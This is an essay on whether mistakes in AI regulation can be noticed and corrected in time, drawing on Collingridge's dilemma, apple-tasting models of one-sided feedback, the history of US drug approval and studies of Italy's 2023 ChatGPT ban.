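# Whether mistakes in AI policy can be noticed in time to correct them

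## The two errors and the steps from mistake to correction

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) with tools they already use for medicines, cars and banks, such as licences, mandatory tests, reporting duties, liability rules and bans. They must choose among these before anyone knows much about what the systems will do or how people will use them, so some of the choices will be wrong, either too strict or too lax.

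Overregulation is a restriction that does more harm than it prevents. Suppose a health ministry demands a two-year clinical trial before hospitals may use any software that reads brain scans. A small firm sells a program that only reorders the radiologist's queue so that likely strokes come first. The firm cannot pay for a trial, so it drops the product, and stroke patients keep waiting their turn. If the program would have saved more of them than its errors would have hurt, the ministry has overregulated this kind of program.

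Underregulation means that a rule is missing or too weak, and an adequate one would have done more good than harm. Suppose a neighbouring country lets hospitals buy scan-reading software freely, with no further requirements. A supplier ships an update that makes the software miss a kind of bleed that mostly affects patients over eighty. Each hospital has a few more bad outcomes a year, among people who often do badly anyway. A rule requiring a re-test after every update would have exposed the fault within a week, for a modest fee.

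Both cases are invented, and both verdicts depend on what would have happened under a different policy, which nobody observes directly. The extra deaths look like ordinary stroke deaths in the country with the trial requirement, and like deaths from old age in the country without the re-testing duty.

*Both eyes open* (2023), a modelling study of markets in which private regulators oversee AI companies, uses "over-regulation" slightly differently, applying it to slowing companies down where the risks are low. This only partly matches the definition above, because a very cheap rule can be worthwhile even when the risk is small, and an expensive rule can be a mistake in a dangerous field if it does nothing about the danger. The study also observes that incentives that deter more unsafe behaviour often make regulators slow down more low-risk companies. A government that tries hard to avoid one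 error will therefore tend to commit more of the other, so it has reason to ask which of the two it would find out about.

### Why a reversible mistake can last

Legislatures can repeal rules and pass missing ones, but an error they could undo still lasts if nobody notices it. The ministry that could withdraw its trial requirement in an afternoon will leave it in place for twenty years if nobody connects the requirement with the stroke deaths.

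Between a mistake and its correction lie five steps:

1. The error leaves a trace, such as a death, a complaint, a cancelled project or an odd entry in a log.
2. Someone observes the trace.
3. Someone attributes it to the policy, tracing the harm or loss back to the rule or to the lack of one.
4. Decision-makers accept the finding.
5. They change the policy.

The two invented countries get stuck at different steps. The firm that dropped its queue program has a record of it in its own files, and its founder knows exactly what she lost. But she cannot show that patients died because the program was dropped, since no hospital in the country ever ran it. Regulators see results only for what they allow, which is known as one-sided feedback. In the country with the faulty update, the evidence is in hospital records, but it is spread so thinly that each hospital sees only a slightly bad year. Once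 one doctor compares outcomes before and after the update, the remaining steps are probably quick.

The chance of a correction is the product of the chances at each step, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an error has certainly left a trace, and officials would certainly change the rule once convinced. Someone observes the trace with probability 0.5. If so, someone attributes it to the policy with probability 0.4, and if that happens, decision-makers accept the finding with probability 0.5. Then

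0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Nine in ten such errors stay in force, even though none of the three chances looks hopeless. If the government hired enough inspectors to make observation certain, the chance of correction would rise only to 0.2. The chance of correction can never exceed the smallest of the three chances, so if attribution had a chance of 0.02, perfect performance at the other steps would still leave the chance of correction at 0.02.

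The correction rate is the chance per year that an error still in force is noticed and reversed. At a constant rate of 0.1, an error has a 59 percent chance of still being in force after five years (0.9 to the fifth power) and a 35 percent chance after ten.

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and the real steps are not independent. A spectacular accident makes observation, attribution and acceptance all more likely, while an inconspicuous loss makes them all less likely. Multiplying the average chance at each step would therefore underestimate how often conspicuous errors get fixed and overestimate how often inconspicuous ones do. A rule can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a change of government. This removes good rules along with bad ones, so it hardly counts as correction.

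### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of why societies correct their technology so badly comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. The philosopher Croy (1996) quotes the book's main passages, with page numbers, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. Trace, observation and attribution belong to the first condition, knowledge, and changing the policy belongs to the second, control. Acceptance does not fit clearly under either, since officials can reject a finding because they doubt it or because they dislike its consequences.

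Collingridge's dilemma of control is that the two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." His example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have altered its design and use, but no one could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the effects, so many other technologies depended on the car that it was difficult to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

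Writing on AI policy often cites the Collingridge dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) argues that because companies continuously deploy AI in high-stakes sectors, people may recognise the bad consequences only after significant harm. It adds that Collingridge never thought the dilemma insurmountable.

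Collingridge wrote about technologies becoming entrenched, but rules can become entrenched too. Auditors and compliance departments can come to depend on a rule for their work, and companies that have paid for approval may want their rivals to pay too. By the time the rule's drawbacks are apparent, some of the people best placed to point them out may have reasons to keep it. This extends Collingridge's argument, and how often it happens with AI rules is an empirical question.

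*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, tests the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but less severe than its starkest form suggests. New technologies often do harm through old mechanisms. Regulators who have never seen a particular engine still understand combustion and its pollutants, so they know roughly what to look for. Collingridge took nuclear power to be the strongest case of his dilemma, but the article counts it as a success, which it attributes largely to a small number of technically competent operators who built layers of precaution into their plants and routines.

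This record is less reassuring about AI than it might seem. The hard cases the article lists include new causal mechanisms, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and diffuse, weakly defined capabilities, and general-purpose AI fits all three rather well. The article also counts regulation that lags and then catches up as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

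### Corrigible decisions

Collingridge meant the dilemma as a problem to get around. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that he criticised it himself and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. The most important of these is the corrigible decision, which is cited much less than the dilemma. On page 32 of the 1980 book, as Croy quotes it, a decision is highly corrigible if, when it is mistaken, "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and imposes only small costs, which people can remove quickly and at little expense.

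That definition begins with discovering the mistake, and ease of reversal is only its last part. The two-year trial requirement would be simple to repeal but is still a poorly corrigible decision, because its harm goes unseen and grows with every stroke patient who waits. Leaving out the re-testing duty is poorly corrigible for a different reason: the fault is easy to fix once someone finds it, but the fix cannot help patients who have already died. Collingridge therefore called for monitoring, which he described as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error." Ordinary evaluation tests whether a policy works, while monitoring in his sense means assuming that the policy may be wrong and looking for the error.

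Croy accepts much of this but objects that corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge himself said. The amount depends on how expensive monitoring is, how much an error costs and how long it takes to fix. Nobody can estimate any of these early in a technology's development. If people in 1908 could not foresee the car's effect on the air, they could not have budgeted for measuring it either. And although some mistakes are certain, they may be too rare or trivial to justify heavy spending on finding them. Croy concludes that corrigibility requires at least a little reliable prediction. He asks only that some of the alternatives under development be corrigible, which is less than Collingridge asked.

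Croy's own test case was artificial intelligence in education. Expert systems, designed to make decisions that teachers used to make, competed with decision-support systems, which give teachers information and analysis. He judged decision support easier to correct, mainly because it left most of the control with people who could adapt to situations nobody had planned for.

The objection has force, but more in some cases than in others. Hospital deaths and software updates already leave records, so looking for errors there costs little. But Croy's doubt about how much to spend applies almost unchanged to the search for products that nobody built.

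In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling examined how the literature on responsible innovation uses Collingridge's ideas. Responsible innovation is a movement in research policy that asks scientists and funders to anticipate the social effects of their work and to involve the public. Genus and Stirling found that this literature often cites Collingridge without engaging with him as deeply. Most citations concern the dilemma, especially the shortage of information in a technology's early stages. The literature often reduces his approach to control to monitoring and a preference for paths that can be corrected, which Genus and Stirling consider incomplete. Collingridge also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, avoid projects with long lead times and huge units, and weaken the dogmatism of experts. His underlying political aim was to give people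 outside the established interests some say over where a technology goes.

One neglected idea, the "hedging circle", describes a mistake that destroys its own evidence. Energy planners forecast high growth in demand, to be safe, and build power stations to match. Consumers use more energy because it is plentiful, so the forecast comes true. The planners see no error because they were watching only for a shortage. An AI licensing rule written with large companies in mind could work the same way. If small firms leave because of it, the assumption that only large ones build such systems becomes correct.

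The other idea concerns acceptance. Dogmatism, in Collingridge's sense, thrives where scrutiny is light or not independent. Genus and Stirling cite Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set an erroneous limit for safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field, the trace of a mistake can be visible for years without persuading anybody with power.

They also find gaps in Collingridge. He never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people would gain influence against stronger interests. His preference for small steps is also a poor fit for problems that need fast and broad change.

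### Clear signals and early signals

Detectability is how likely an error is to produce evidence that someone sees and recognises as a sign of the error, and how soon this happens. A signal is clear when a fair-minded observer can attribute it to the policy without a long dispute, and early when it arrives while a correction can still prevent most of the damage. Many signals have only one of these properties. Lung cancer among asbestos workers became a clear signal, but it came some twenty years after they had breathed the dust. The founder who abandons her queue program gives an early signal, on the day the rule takes effect, but it is hard to interpret because companies complain about good rules as well.

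Clarity mostly determines whether attribution and acceptance succeed, but their success does less good the later it comes. If the detection lag, the time between an event and the moment someone able to act on it learns of it, is long, even a perfectly clear finding can come too late to prevent the harm.

There are reasonable arguments that a needless rule is harder to notice than a missing one, and reasonable arguments for the opposite. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the benefits of innovation as typically anticipated, concrete, immediate and private, and its harms as unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. If so, a firm that loses an expected benefit to a needless rule knows it at once and has a motive to speak up, while people harmed by a missing rule may not know it for years. But patients whom a blocked product would have saved never learn of it, and a disaster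 that follows from a missing rule is hard to overlook. The questions for each error are therefore how clear a signal it produces and how early that signal comes.

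## Why a restriction hides its own costs

The patients who keep waiting under the invented trial requirement suffer a loss that hospitals do not record. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat described losses like this in his 1850 essay *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*, available in English from Econlib. A boy breaks a window, and his father pays a glazier six francs for a new pane. The neighbours console the father by asking what would become of glaziers if nobody ever broke windows. The glazier does gain, but the father would otherwise have spent his six francs on something else, perhaps a pair of shoes, and nobody can point to the shoemaker who missed the sale. Bastiat described the shoemaker as the person "who is always in the shadow". He applied the same reasoning to trade restrictions, which he considered a partial form of destruction.

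Bastiat did expect people to learn in the end. He wrote that experience teaches effectively but brutally, as when people learn that fire burns by burning themselves. People can learn this way about a dangerous product on open sale, because it hurts its buyers. A ban on a useful product also hurts people, but they have no experience of the product to learn from. Computer scientists and organisation theorists have since worked out how this lack of experience affects anyone who learns from results.

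### Learning only from what one accepts

Computer scientists call the problem apple tasting, and *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) is the standard treatment. A learner sees apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out only about the apples it tastes. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Users notice when a spam filter lets junk through, but they seldom check the messages it has thrown out. A court that keeps someone in prison because it predicts another crime never learns whether that person would have committed it.

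The missing information has a price, and the mathematics shows how large it can be. Suppose that a learner able to see inside every apple would taste at most R rotten ones and discard at most G good ones before it could tell them apart. Long and colleagues converted any such learner into one that works with one-sided feedback. Over T apples, its expected number of mistakes is at most

R + 2√(T × G).

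The square root appears because the learner now has to taste some apples that look bad. If it tastes each of them with probability p, it wastes at most pT tastings on rotten apples. It discovers each wrong belief after 1/p occasions on average, so it discards at most about G/p good apples. The sum pT + G/p is smallest when p = √(G/T), where it equals 2√(T × G). If R and G are both 10 and there are 10,000 apples, a fully informed learner makes at most 20 mistakes. The learner with one-sided feedback should taste about 3 percent of the apples that look bad, and its limit is 642 mistakes. A learner that never tastes an apple it distrusts has no limit, because it can keep discarding the same good variety forever.

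How much this matters depends on how common bad apples are. Raman and colleagues compare two extreme cases. If exactly one variety among infinitely many is rotten, the learner can taste everything and will make only one mistake. If exactly one variety is good, the learner has to bite into rotten apples to find it, and even the best strategy makes more and more mistakes as the apples keep coming. If the learner found out whether each apple was rotten even without tasting it, it would make only one mistake in either case. Allowing products by default is therefore a way to learn with few mistakes where harmful products are rare, but it leads to many mistakes where they are common. The model also treats all mistakes as equally bad and assumes that the learner survives every bite.

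The 3 percent rule roughly amounts to approving dangerous-looking products by lottery, which few regulators could do. Until recently, nearly every known method for the problem also relied on chance. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* provides a method that does not, and that works wherever learning is possible, though its limit on mistakes is somewhat higher.

Organisation theorists reached a similar result. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, studied people and organisations that repeat what has worked and drop what has failed. These learners become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially new and risky ones. They keep trying options they overrate, which corrects the error, but they stop trying options they underrate, so that error persists. This is called the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids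 cold stoves too. It can happen even to learners who are neither timid nor unreasonable.

A restriction can hide its own costs even if it isn't a complete ban. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) examines learners who keep trying an unpromising option, but less often. To adapt its example to a government agency, suppose a technology has an average effect of exactly zero, and results vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. The agency runs two trials. If their average is positive, it runs ten more, and if it is negative, it runs one more. After a first average of +1, the ten new trials dilute the early luck, and the expected final average is 1/6. After a first average of −1, the single new trial dilutes very little, and the expected final average is −2/3. Over many agencies, the mean estimate is −0.141, and almost 59 percent conclude that the technology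 does harm.

The bias shrinks as trials accumulate, so an agency that restricts a technology to a few pilot sites after a bad start will probably learn the truth about it, but slowly. Weighing small samples correctly helps only partly. Denrell shows that learners who do this are right on average, but most still underestimate an option if they test it less whenever it looks bad.

There are two ways to reduce this problem, and both have drawbacks. One is to learn more slowly or forget more. Denrell and March found that such learners are less likely to reject a good option on little evidence, but they also stay longer with bad ones. The other is to learn from other people. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, points out that friends and employers expose people to things they would have avoided on their own. For a regulator, the nearest equivalent is a country that allowed the product.

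### A regulator whose record improves

Suppose companies propose 100 AI products, and 80 of them would do more good than harm. The regulator cannot always tell which. It blocks 40 products, including 30 good ones, and allows 60, including 10 harmful ones. It has made 40 errors, but only the 10 harmful products on the market produce injuries, complaints and newspaper stories. Under public pressure, the regulator tightens its standard and blocks 60 products, including 42 good ones, and allows only 2 harmful ones.

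| | Before tightening | After tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Products allowed | 60 | 40 |
| Harmful products allowed (visible errors) | 10 | 2 |
| Products blocked | 40 | 60 |
| Good products blocked (hidden errors) | 30 | 42 |
| All errors | 40 | 44 |

The total number of errors has gone up, but visible errors have fallen by four fifths and the share of harmful products on the market has dropped from one in six to one in twenty. An honest official would therefore report that the reform worked.

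Studying its own records more carefully would not show the regulator how many errors it has made. After the reform it sees 40 products on sale, 2 of which do harm. It would see the same if all 60 blocked products were harmful, and in that case it would have made 2 errors instead of 44. Only information about the blocked products can distinguish these two cases.

A higher count of errors does not prove that the tightening was overregulation, because the errors can differ in size. The reform stopped 8 more harmful products and 12 more good ones, so it was worth it if the average harmful product does more than one and a half times as much damage as the average good one does good. The regulator's successes are also just as hard to see as its mistakes. Nobody suffers from the 18 harmful products it now blocks, so the rule's defenders have as much trouble finding evidence as its opponents.

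### Drug approval in the United States

Economists have argued about this longest in the case of medicines. Since 1938 companies have needed safety clearance for new drugs from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 also required companies to prove that a drug was effective, gave the FDA control over clinical tests, and removed its 180-day deadline for objecting to an application.

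The 1962 amendments followed a conspicuous disaster in Europe, where the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubted that Congress would have acted without the disaster. Yet the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old law, and Senator Kefauver's hearings had mainly concerned overpriced drugs of doubtful value. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, adds that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the news broke, and cites two drug researchers who believe that the 1962 rules would not have stopped it. If they are right, the visible harm quickly led Congress to correct a different problem.

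The best-known statement of the asymmetry is *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, by the economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok. If the FDA approves a drug that kills a child, reporters interview the parents, and the company and the officials are blamed. Complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews follow, and the drug comes off the market. If the FDA holds back a drug that would have saved the child, the parents probably never hear of it. Klein and Tabarrok therefore call approving a bad drug a self-correcting error and withholding a good one an error that nothing corrects. They conclude that a government should guard more carefully against the second kind.

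Their evidence on how officials behave comes largely from Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s his team was ready to approve a genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were convincing but refused to sign, because of how a quick approval would look if something went wrong. This is a critic's recollection, and one case cannot show how common such refusals were. Miller does give a reason officials might fear speed. In 1976 the FDA approved a swine flu vaccine that temporarily paralysed a small number of people, and the press and Congress reacted at once.

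In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), Tabarrok wrote that the bodies of the victims of delay lie in "an invisible graveyard". He was discussing a study by Montazerhodjat and Lo, who asked how large a risk of approving a useless drug regulators should accept for different diseases. The usual standard is 2.5 percent. They calculated an optimum of 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, because its advanced form kills almost everyone who has it and a dying patient loses little by trying a drug that fails. For prostate cancer their optimum was 1.2 percent. On these estimates, a single threshold is too strict for some diseases and slightly too lax for others.

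### Counting drugs that never existed

Measuring the cost of the 1962 amendments required an estimate of the value of drugs that no company had developed. Peltzman first estimated how many there were. With data from 1948 to 1962, he built a model that used the volume of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs to predict how many new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not sold before) would reach the market each year. The model explained 80 percent of the variation in those years, including most of a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 shortly before the amendments. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 a year, but companies introduced about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

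The law was meant to get rid of useless drugs, so having fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman looked for signs that the FDA was sorting good drugs from bad. Drugs introduced after 1962 did not keep their sales better than earlier ones, as they should have if doctors were being disappointed less often. Drugs that the American Medical Association considered ineffective were more numerous before 1963, but they made up a somewhat larger share of sales afterwards. Peltzman concluded that the amendments harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of him in a libertarian magazine, put the net cost at 300 to 400 million dollars a year.

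No patient could have noticed this loss, and an economist needed a model and eight years of data after the change to estimate it. Comparisons between countries gave a more direct view. In 1960 and 1961, the United States introduced new drugs at a rate 13 percent higher than Britain's. From 1966 to 1971, the American rate was about half the British one. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, reports further evidence of what critics called the drug lag. Wardell and Lasagna found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs available than British doctors. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster.

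These comparisons had an effect that Peltzman's missing drugs alone did not, because they concerned drugs that existed and that doctors abroad were prescribing. Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, 17 years after the amendments, and the FDA set up a fast track for important new drugs. Further reforms under President Reagan helped cut approval times for such drugs by up to 40 percent, to 19 months on average.

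The FDA then approved the arthritis drug Oraflex on the fast track, relying partly on foreign data. Its maker had to withdraw it after it proved toxic to 61 British and 11 American patients, and critics demanded stricter rules. The error was visible within months of approval. Gieringer reports that some patients said no other drug had helped them as much, but their loss attracted less attention.

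### What critics reply

The main objection to Peltzman's estimate is that he blamed the whole decline on regulation. Gieringer, who shares his general view, gives reasons to doubt this. The slowdown began some months before the amendments took effect, and other countries had a similar one. Drug companies may also have become more cautious on their own, because thalidomide had frightened their customers.

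Peltzman had a partial answer. His model already accounted for the decline before 1962, and new drugs became scarcer in the United States relative to Britain, which a worldwide cause would not explain. He also noted that many British drugs came from companies with large sales in America. If American testing costs made a drug unprofitable, these companies might have developed it for neither country, so the American law may have caused part of the foreign decline. This is plausible, but it weakens the comparison as evidence, because a country affected by another country's rule no longer shows what would have happened without that rule.

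Another objection is that Peltzman inferred the benefits of drugs from what people paid for them, and Gieringer points out that worthless and even harmful patent medicines have often sold very well. Gieringer counted lives instead, reasoning that if a drug saves 1,000 people a year, a year's delay would lead to about 1,000 deaths. This avoids putting a price on health, but it requires knowing how much of the fall in death rates came from drugs. For most diseases, Gieringer had to make best guesses from death statistics and conversations with medical experts.

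Economists have always been divided on this argument. A dissertation by James Jondrow found that the benefits of the effectiveness requirement exceeded the cost of the additional tests, although it left out the cost of delay. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) disputed Peltzman's article in the journal that had published it, in a comment with the same title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. But Steven Wiggins used only data from the 1970s, when the fall around 1962 could no longer distort the result, and still found that regulation reduced the introduction of new drugs by 60 percent.

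The amendments therefore probably reduced the number of new drugs, but how much patients lost is much less certain. Peltzman's article also set aside the effects on safety, which he treated in a longer study. Many of the works with the highest cost estimates come from writers or institutions that generally favour less regulation. Their opponents also make assumptions, and nobody can rerun the 1960s without the amendments to test either side's claims. A Cato Institute essay on drug policy describes the reception of such estimates among policymakers as "exceedingly chilly". *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, on Klein and Tabarrok's website, adds a comparison with off-label prescribing, in which doctors use approved drugs for purposes the FDA has never approved. This comparison could provide some of the missing evidence from within the country, because one part of the market has looser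 rules than another.

### Losses with a name

Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, looked for cases in which the missing product was already known. One was generic drugs, copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Patients have taken the originals for years, so a delay protects hardly anyone from an ineffective drug. In 2015 the FDA had thousands of applications for generics waiting, and the median approval took 42 months. In 2017 a new commissioner and a new law gave priority to drugs with few competing makers. Approvals rose from 54 to 73 a month. Relative to other prices, prescription prices had risen 3.7 percent over the previous two years, and they fell 1.5 percent over the next two.

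The timing fits Mulligan's explanation but does not prove it. In the two years after the commissioner left, approvals dropped to 61 a month, yet relative prices fell even faster, by 5.1 percent. Changes in enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, may also have affected prices, and Mulligan says this needs more research. He estimated the net benefit of easier entry between 2012 and 2020 at about one percent of what a drug earns before its patent expires. His estimate is probably lower than Peltzman's, but it is based on products whose quality was known.

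His other case was the Covid-19 vaccines. He assumed that the virus would kill 500,000 Americans a year, that vaccines would prevent 90 percent of these deaths, and that each death cost 2.1 million dollars, a low figure that reflects the age and illnesses of most victims. A six-month delay would then cost

0.5 × 500,000 × 0.9 × 2.1 million dollars ≈ 0.47 trillion dollars.

When he also counted the work, schooling and other activities that people gave up to avoid infection, the cost came to between 0.7 and 2 trillion dollars. Parts of this calculation are open to dispute, especially the value of lost activity. It also measures the cost of delaying vaccines that turned out to work, and regulators could not know in the summer of 2020 that they would. Still, people knew which disease the missing vaccines were for and what life was like without them, whereas nobody could name Peltzman's 25 missing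 drugs a year or identify the patients they would have helped.

### AIDS and the rules of the 1990s

People with AIDS were the main exception to the silence of patients. Klein and Tabarrok cite AIDS as one of the rare cases in which the FDA drew much criticism for withholding drugs, though they think officials could still defend themselves by saying they were doing their job. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP demonstrated outside the agency's headquarters. The demonstrators were sick or had sick friends, and many followed the research closely enough to know which drugs were in trials, so they could name the people who were dying and the drugs those people were waiting for.

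Several circumstances helped the AIDS activists. The disease was fatal and had few treatments, so an unproven drug was a reasonable gamble. The patients knew their diagnosis, and many already knew one another. None of this holds for the stroke patients in the invented country, who do not know that a queue program was ever possible, or for people whose disease no company has tried to treat. The activists could protest against the delay of a drug in trials, but not against the absence of a drug nobody had begun to develop. By most of the estimates above, the drugs never developed may be the greater loss.

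In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients on the strength of an early sign, such as a blood count, provided the company goes on to confirm the benefit. The same year, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies began to pay the FDA for reviews and the agency had to meet targets for completing them. AIDS activism was one of several causes of these changes. Critics of the drug lag had been pressing for faster reviews since the 1970s, and companies stood to gain from them.

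Studies that Mulligan cites found that user fees shortened approval times, and one of them, by Philipson and colleagues, estimated large gains for patients and companies at little cost in safety. But in 2000 the journalist David Willman attacked the FDA for approving dangerous drugs too quickly. Klein and Tabarrok replied that the agency had withdrawn more drugs only because it had approved more, and that the rate of withdrawals had not risen. That is a fair reply to a simple count of withdrawn drugs but a weaker one on safety, because a drug can harm people for years without being withdrawn.

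The fee system for generics shows how much the success of fees depended on who benefited. Congress introduced fees for generic applications in 2012 for the same purpose as the 1992 law, but the median approval time rose from 32 to 42 months by 2015. Mulligan suggests that the 1992 law worked because it benefited manufacturers, patients and the FDA. Faster approval of generics moves money from companies whose patents have expired to millions of patients, few of whom would notice that a generic was missing from the pharmacy. Patients had no group like ACT UP to campaign for generic blood pressure pills.

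### Where AI differs from medicines

AI companies often know more about what a rule has stopped than drug companies do. A drug company that shelves a compound usually does not know whether it would have worked, because only expensive human trials could have shown that. A software company can run a finished program on old records. The founder who gave up her queue program could replay last year's scans in the order the program would have chosen and count how many strokes the radiologist would have seen an hour earlier. That count would be much better evidence than her word alone, but it would not show that patients would have recovered.

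Someone who knows what a restriction has prevented may have reasons to keep it to herself. Klein and Tabarrok observe that drug companies, which know the FDA's mistakes best, are particularly reluctant to antagonise it, and AI companies that need a regulator's goodwill are in the same position. Companies that do speak up have an interest in exaggerating the costs, and a program that nobody started to write can't be run to see what it would have done.

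Software also crosses borders more easily than pills. Researchers and government auditors took years to document the drug lag. When a company releases an AI assistant in one country and withholds it in another, people in the second country can read about it the same day, and some will find a way to use it. Delays should therefore be noticed sooner, and economists have begun to use such differences to measure what rules on software cost. The restriction also does less harm because some people get around it.

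Peltzman's point about British drugs also applies here. If a large market adopts a strict rule, companies may design their products to comply and sell the same version everywhere. Other countries would then have the restricted product too, so comparing them with that market would show no difference. This would happen most easily with rules on how companies train a model, because training is expensive and few companies would do it twice.

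The FDA also kept better records of what it held back than most AI regulators are likely to have. Every drug application has an arrival date and a decision date, so anyone could calculate the delay and compare it with Britain's. A licensing system for AI would produce similar dates. Liability rules and general duties would not, because a company worried about being sued drops the project without applying to anyone.

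The other half of Klein and Tabarrok's claim, that approving a bad product is a self-correcting mistake, also depends partly on how medicine works. A severe reaction can be traced to a drug through the patient's doctor, the prescription and the label on the box, and companies continue to study drugs after approval. Even so, a drug that slightly raises the risk of a common illness can go unnoticed for a long time. An AI system that gives slightly worse advice to millions of people leaves fewer such records unless somebody has arranged to keep them.

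## Measuring what a restriction on AI or software cost

Economists usually look for a restriction's hidden losses by comparing a place where it applies with one where it does not, as critics of the FDA did with American and British drugs. The standard method is difference-in-differences, which the example of the invented health ministry can illustrate.

Suppose the median stroke patient in the ministry's country waits 60 minutes for a radiologist to read the scan, against 50 minutes in the neighbouring country, where hospitals may buy any software they like. Then the trial requirement takes effect. Two years later the waits are 58 and 40 minutes. An official who looks only at the ministry's own figures sees a small improvement. An economist would go through four steps:

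1. Measure the gap before the rule: 60 − 50 = 10 minutes.
2. Measure the gap after the rule: 58 − 40 = 18 minutes.
3. Subtract the first gap from the second: 18 − 10 = 8 minutes.
4. Attribute the 8 minutes to the rule, on the assumption that without it the wait would have fallen by 10 minutes in both countries.

The first gap matters because countries differ for reasons unrelated to the rule. The neighbour may always have had more radiologists, and someone who compared the two countries only after the rule took effect would blame the ministry for all 18 minutes.

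Economists call the assumption in the fourth step parallel trends. Researchers can't check it directly, but they can check whether the two countries followed similar trends in earlier years. They can also run a placebo test, repeating the analysis with a false start date for the rule to see whether it still shows an effect. Finally, they can replace the neighbour with another country to see whether the answer changes. But if the neighbour hired a hundred radiologists in the year the rule began, the first two checks could find no problem and the 8-minute estimate would still be wrong.

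### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that its maker, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The ban was sudden, covered only Italy and lasted about four weeks, so it was close to an experiment. Programmers were among those most likely to miss ChatGPT, and their work is well recorded because the code-sharing site GitHub logs the time of every change to its public projects.

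Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) made a first estimate of the ban's effect while it was still in force, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they replaced it with one based on more than four times as many programmers. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over a longer period in *Beyond Code*.

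| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, June 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the ban began | 19 days | 14 months | 26 months |
| GitHub users | over 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period compared | 2 working days before and after | 4 working days before and after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
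| Main finding | Releases of new software down about 50 percent | No significant overall change in output | Productivity down 6.4 percent |

The first estimate was the most alarming but had the weakest support. It applied only to programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an ordinary day, 2.4 percent of them released a finished version of a program. That share fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. This headline finding was the only significant result out of eight. The three other measures of these programmers' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any of the four measures for programmers who listed no organisation.

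In the larger study, the only significant overall effect was that Italians closed fewer issues, the bug reports and requests filed on a project. Programmers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later seemed to benefit from the ban. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave beginners wrong answers that they could not recognise as wrong. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They add that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. The results stayed similar when Kreitmeir and Raschky dropped each comparison country in turn, and placebo tests on the weekend before the ban and on Easter week of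 2022 produced no similar pattern.

Bonabi and colleagues disagree about beginners, who in their data gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT. They argue that four days is too short, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They also measured how much programmers used programming languages that were new to them, which the earlier papers left out. This fell by 8.4 percent during the ban. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 percent more. Researchers could observe the ban's effect both when it began and when it ended, which is rare.

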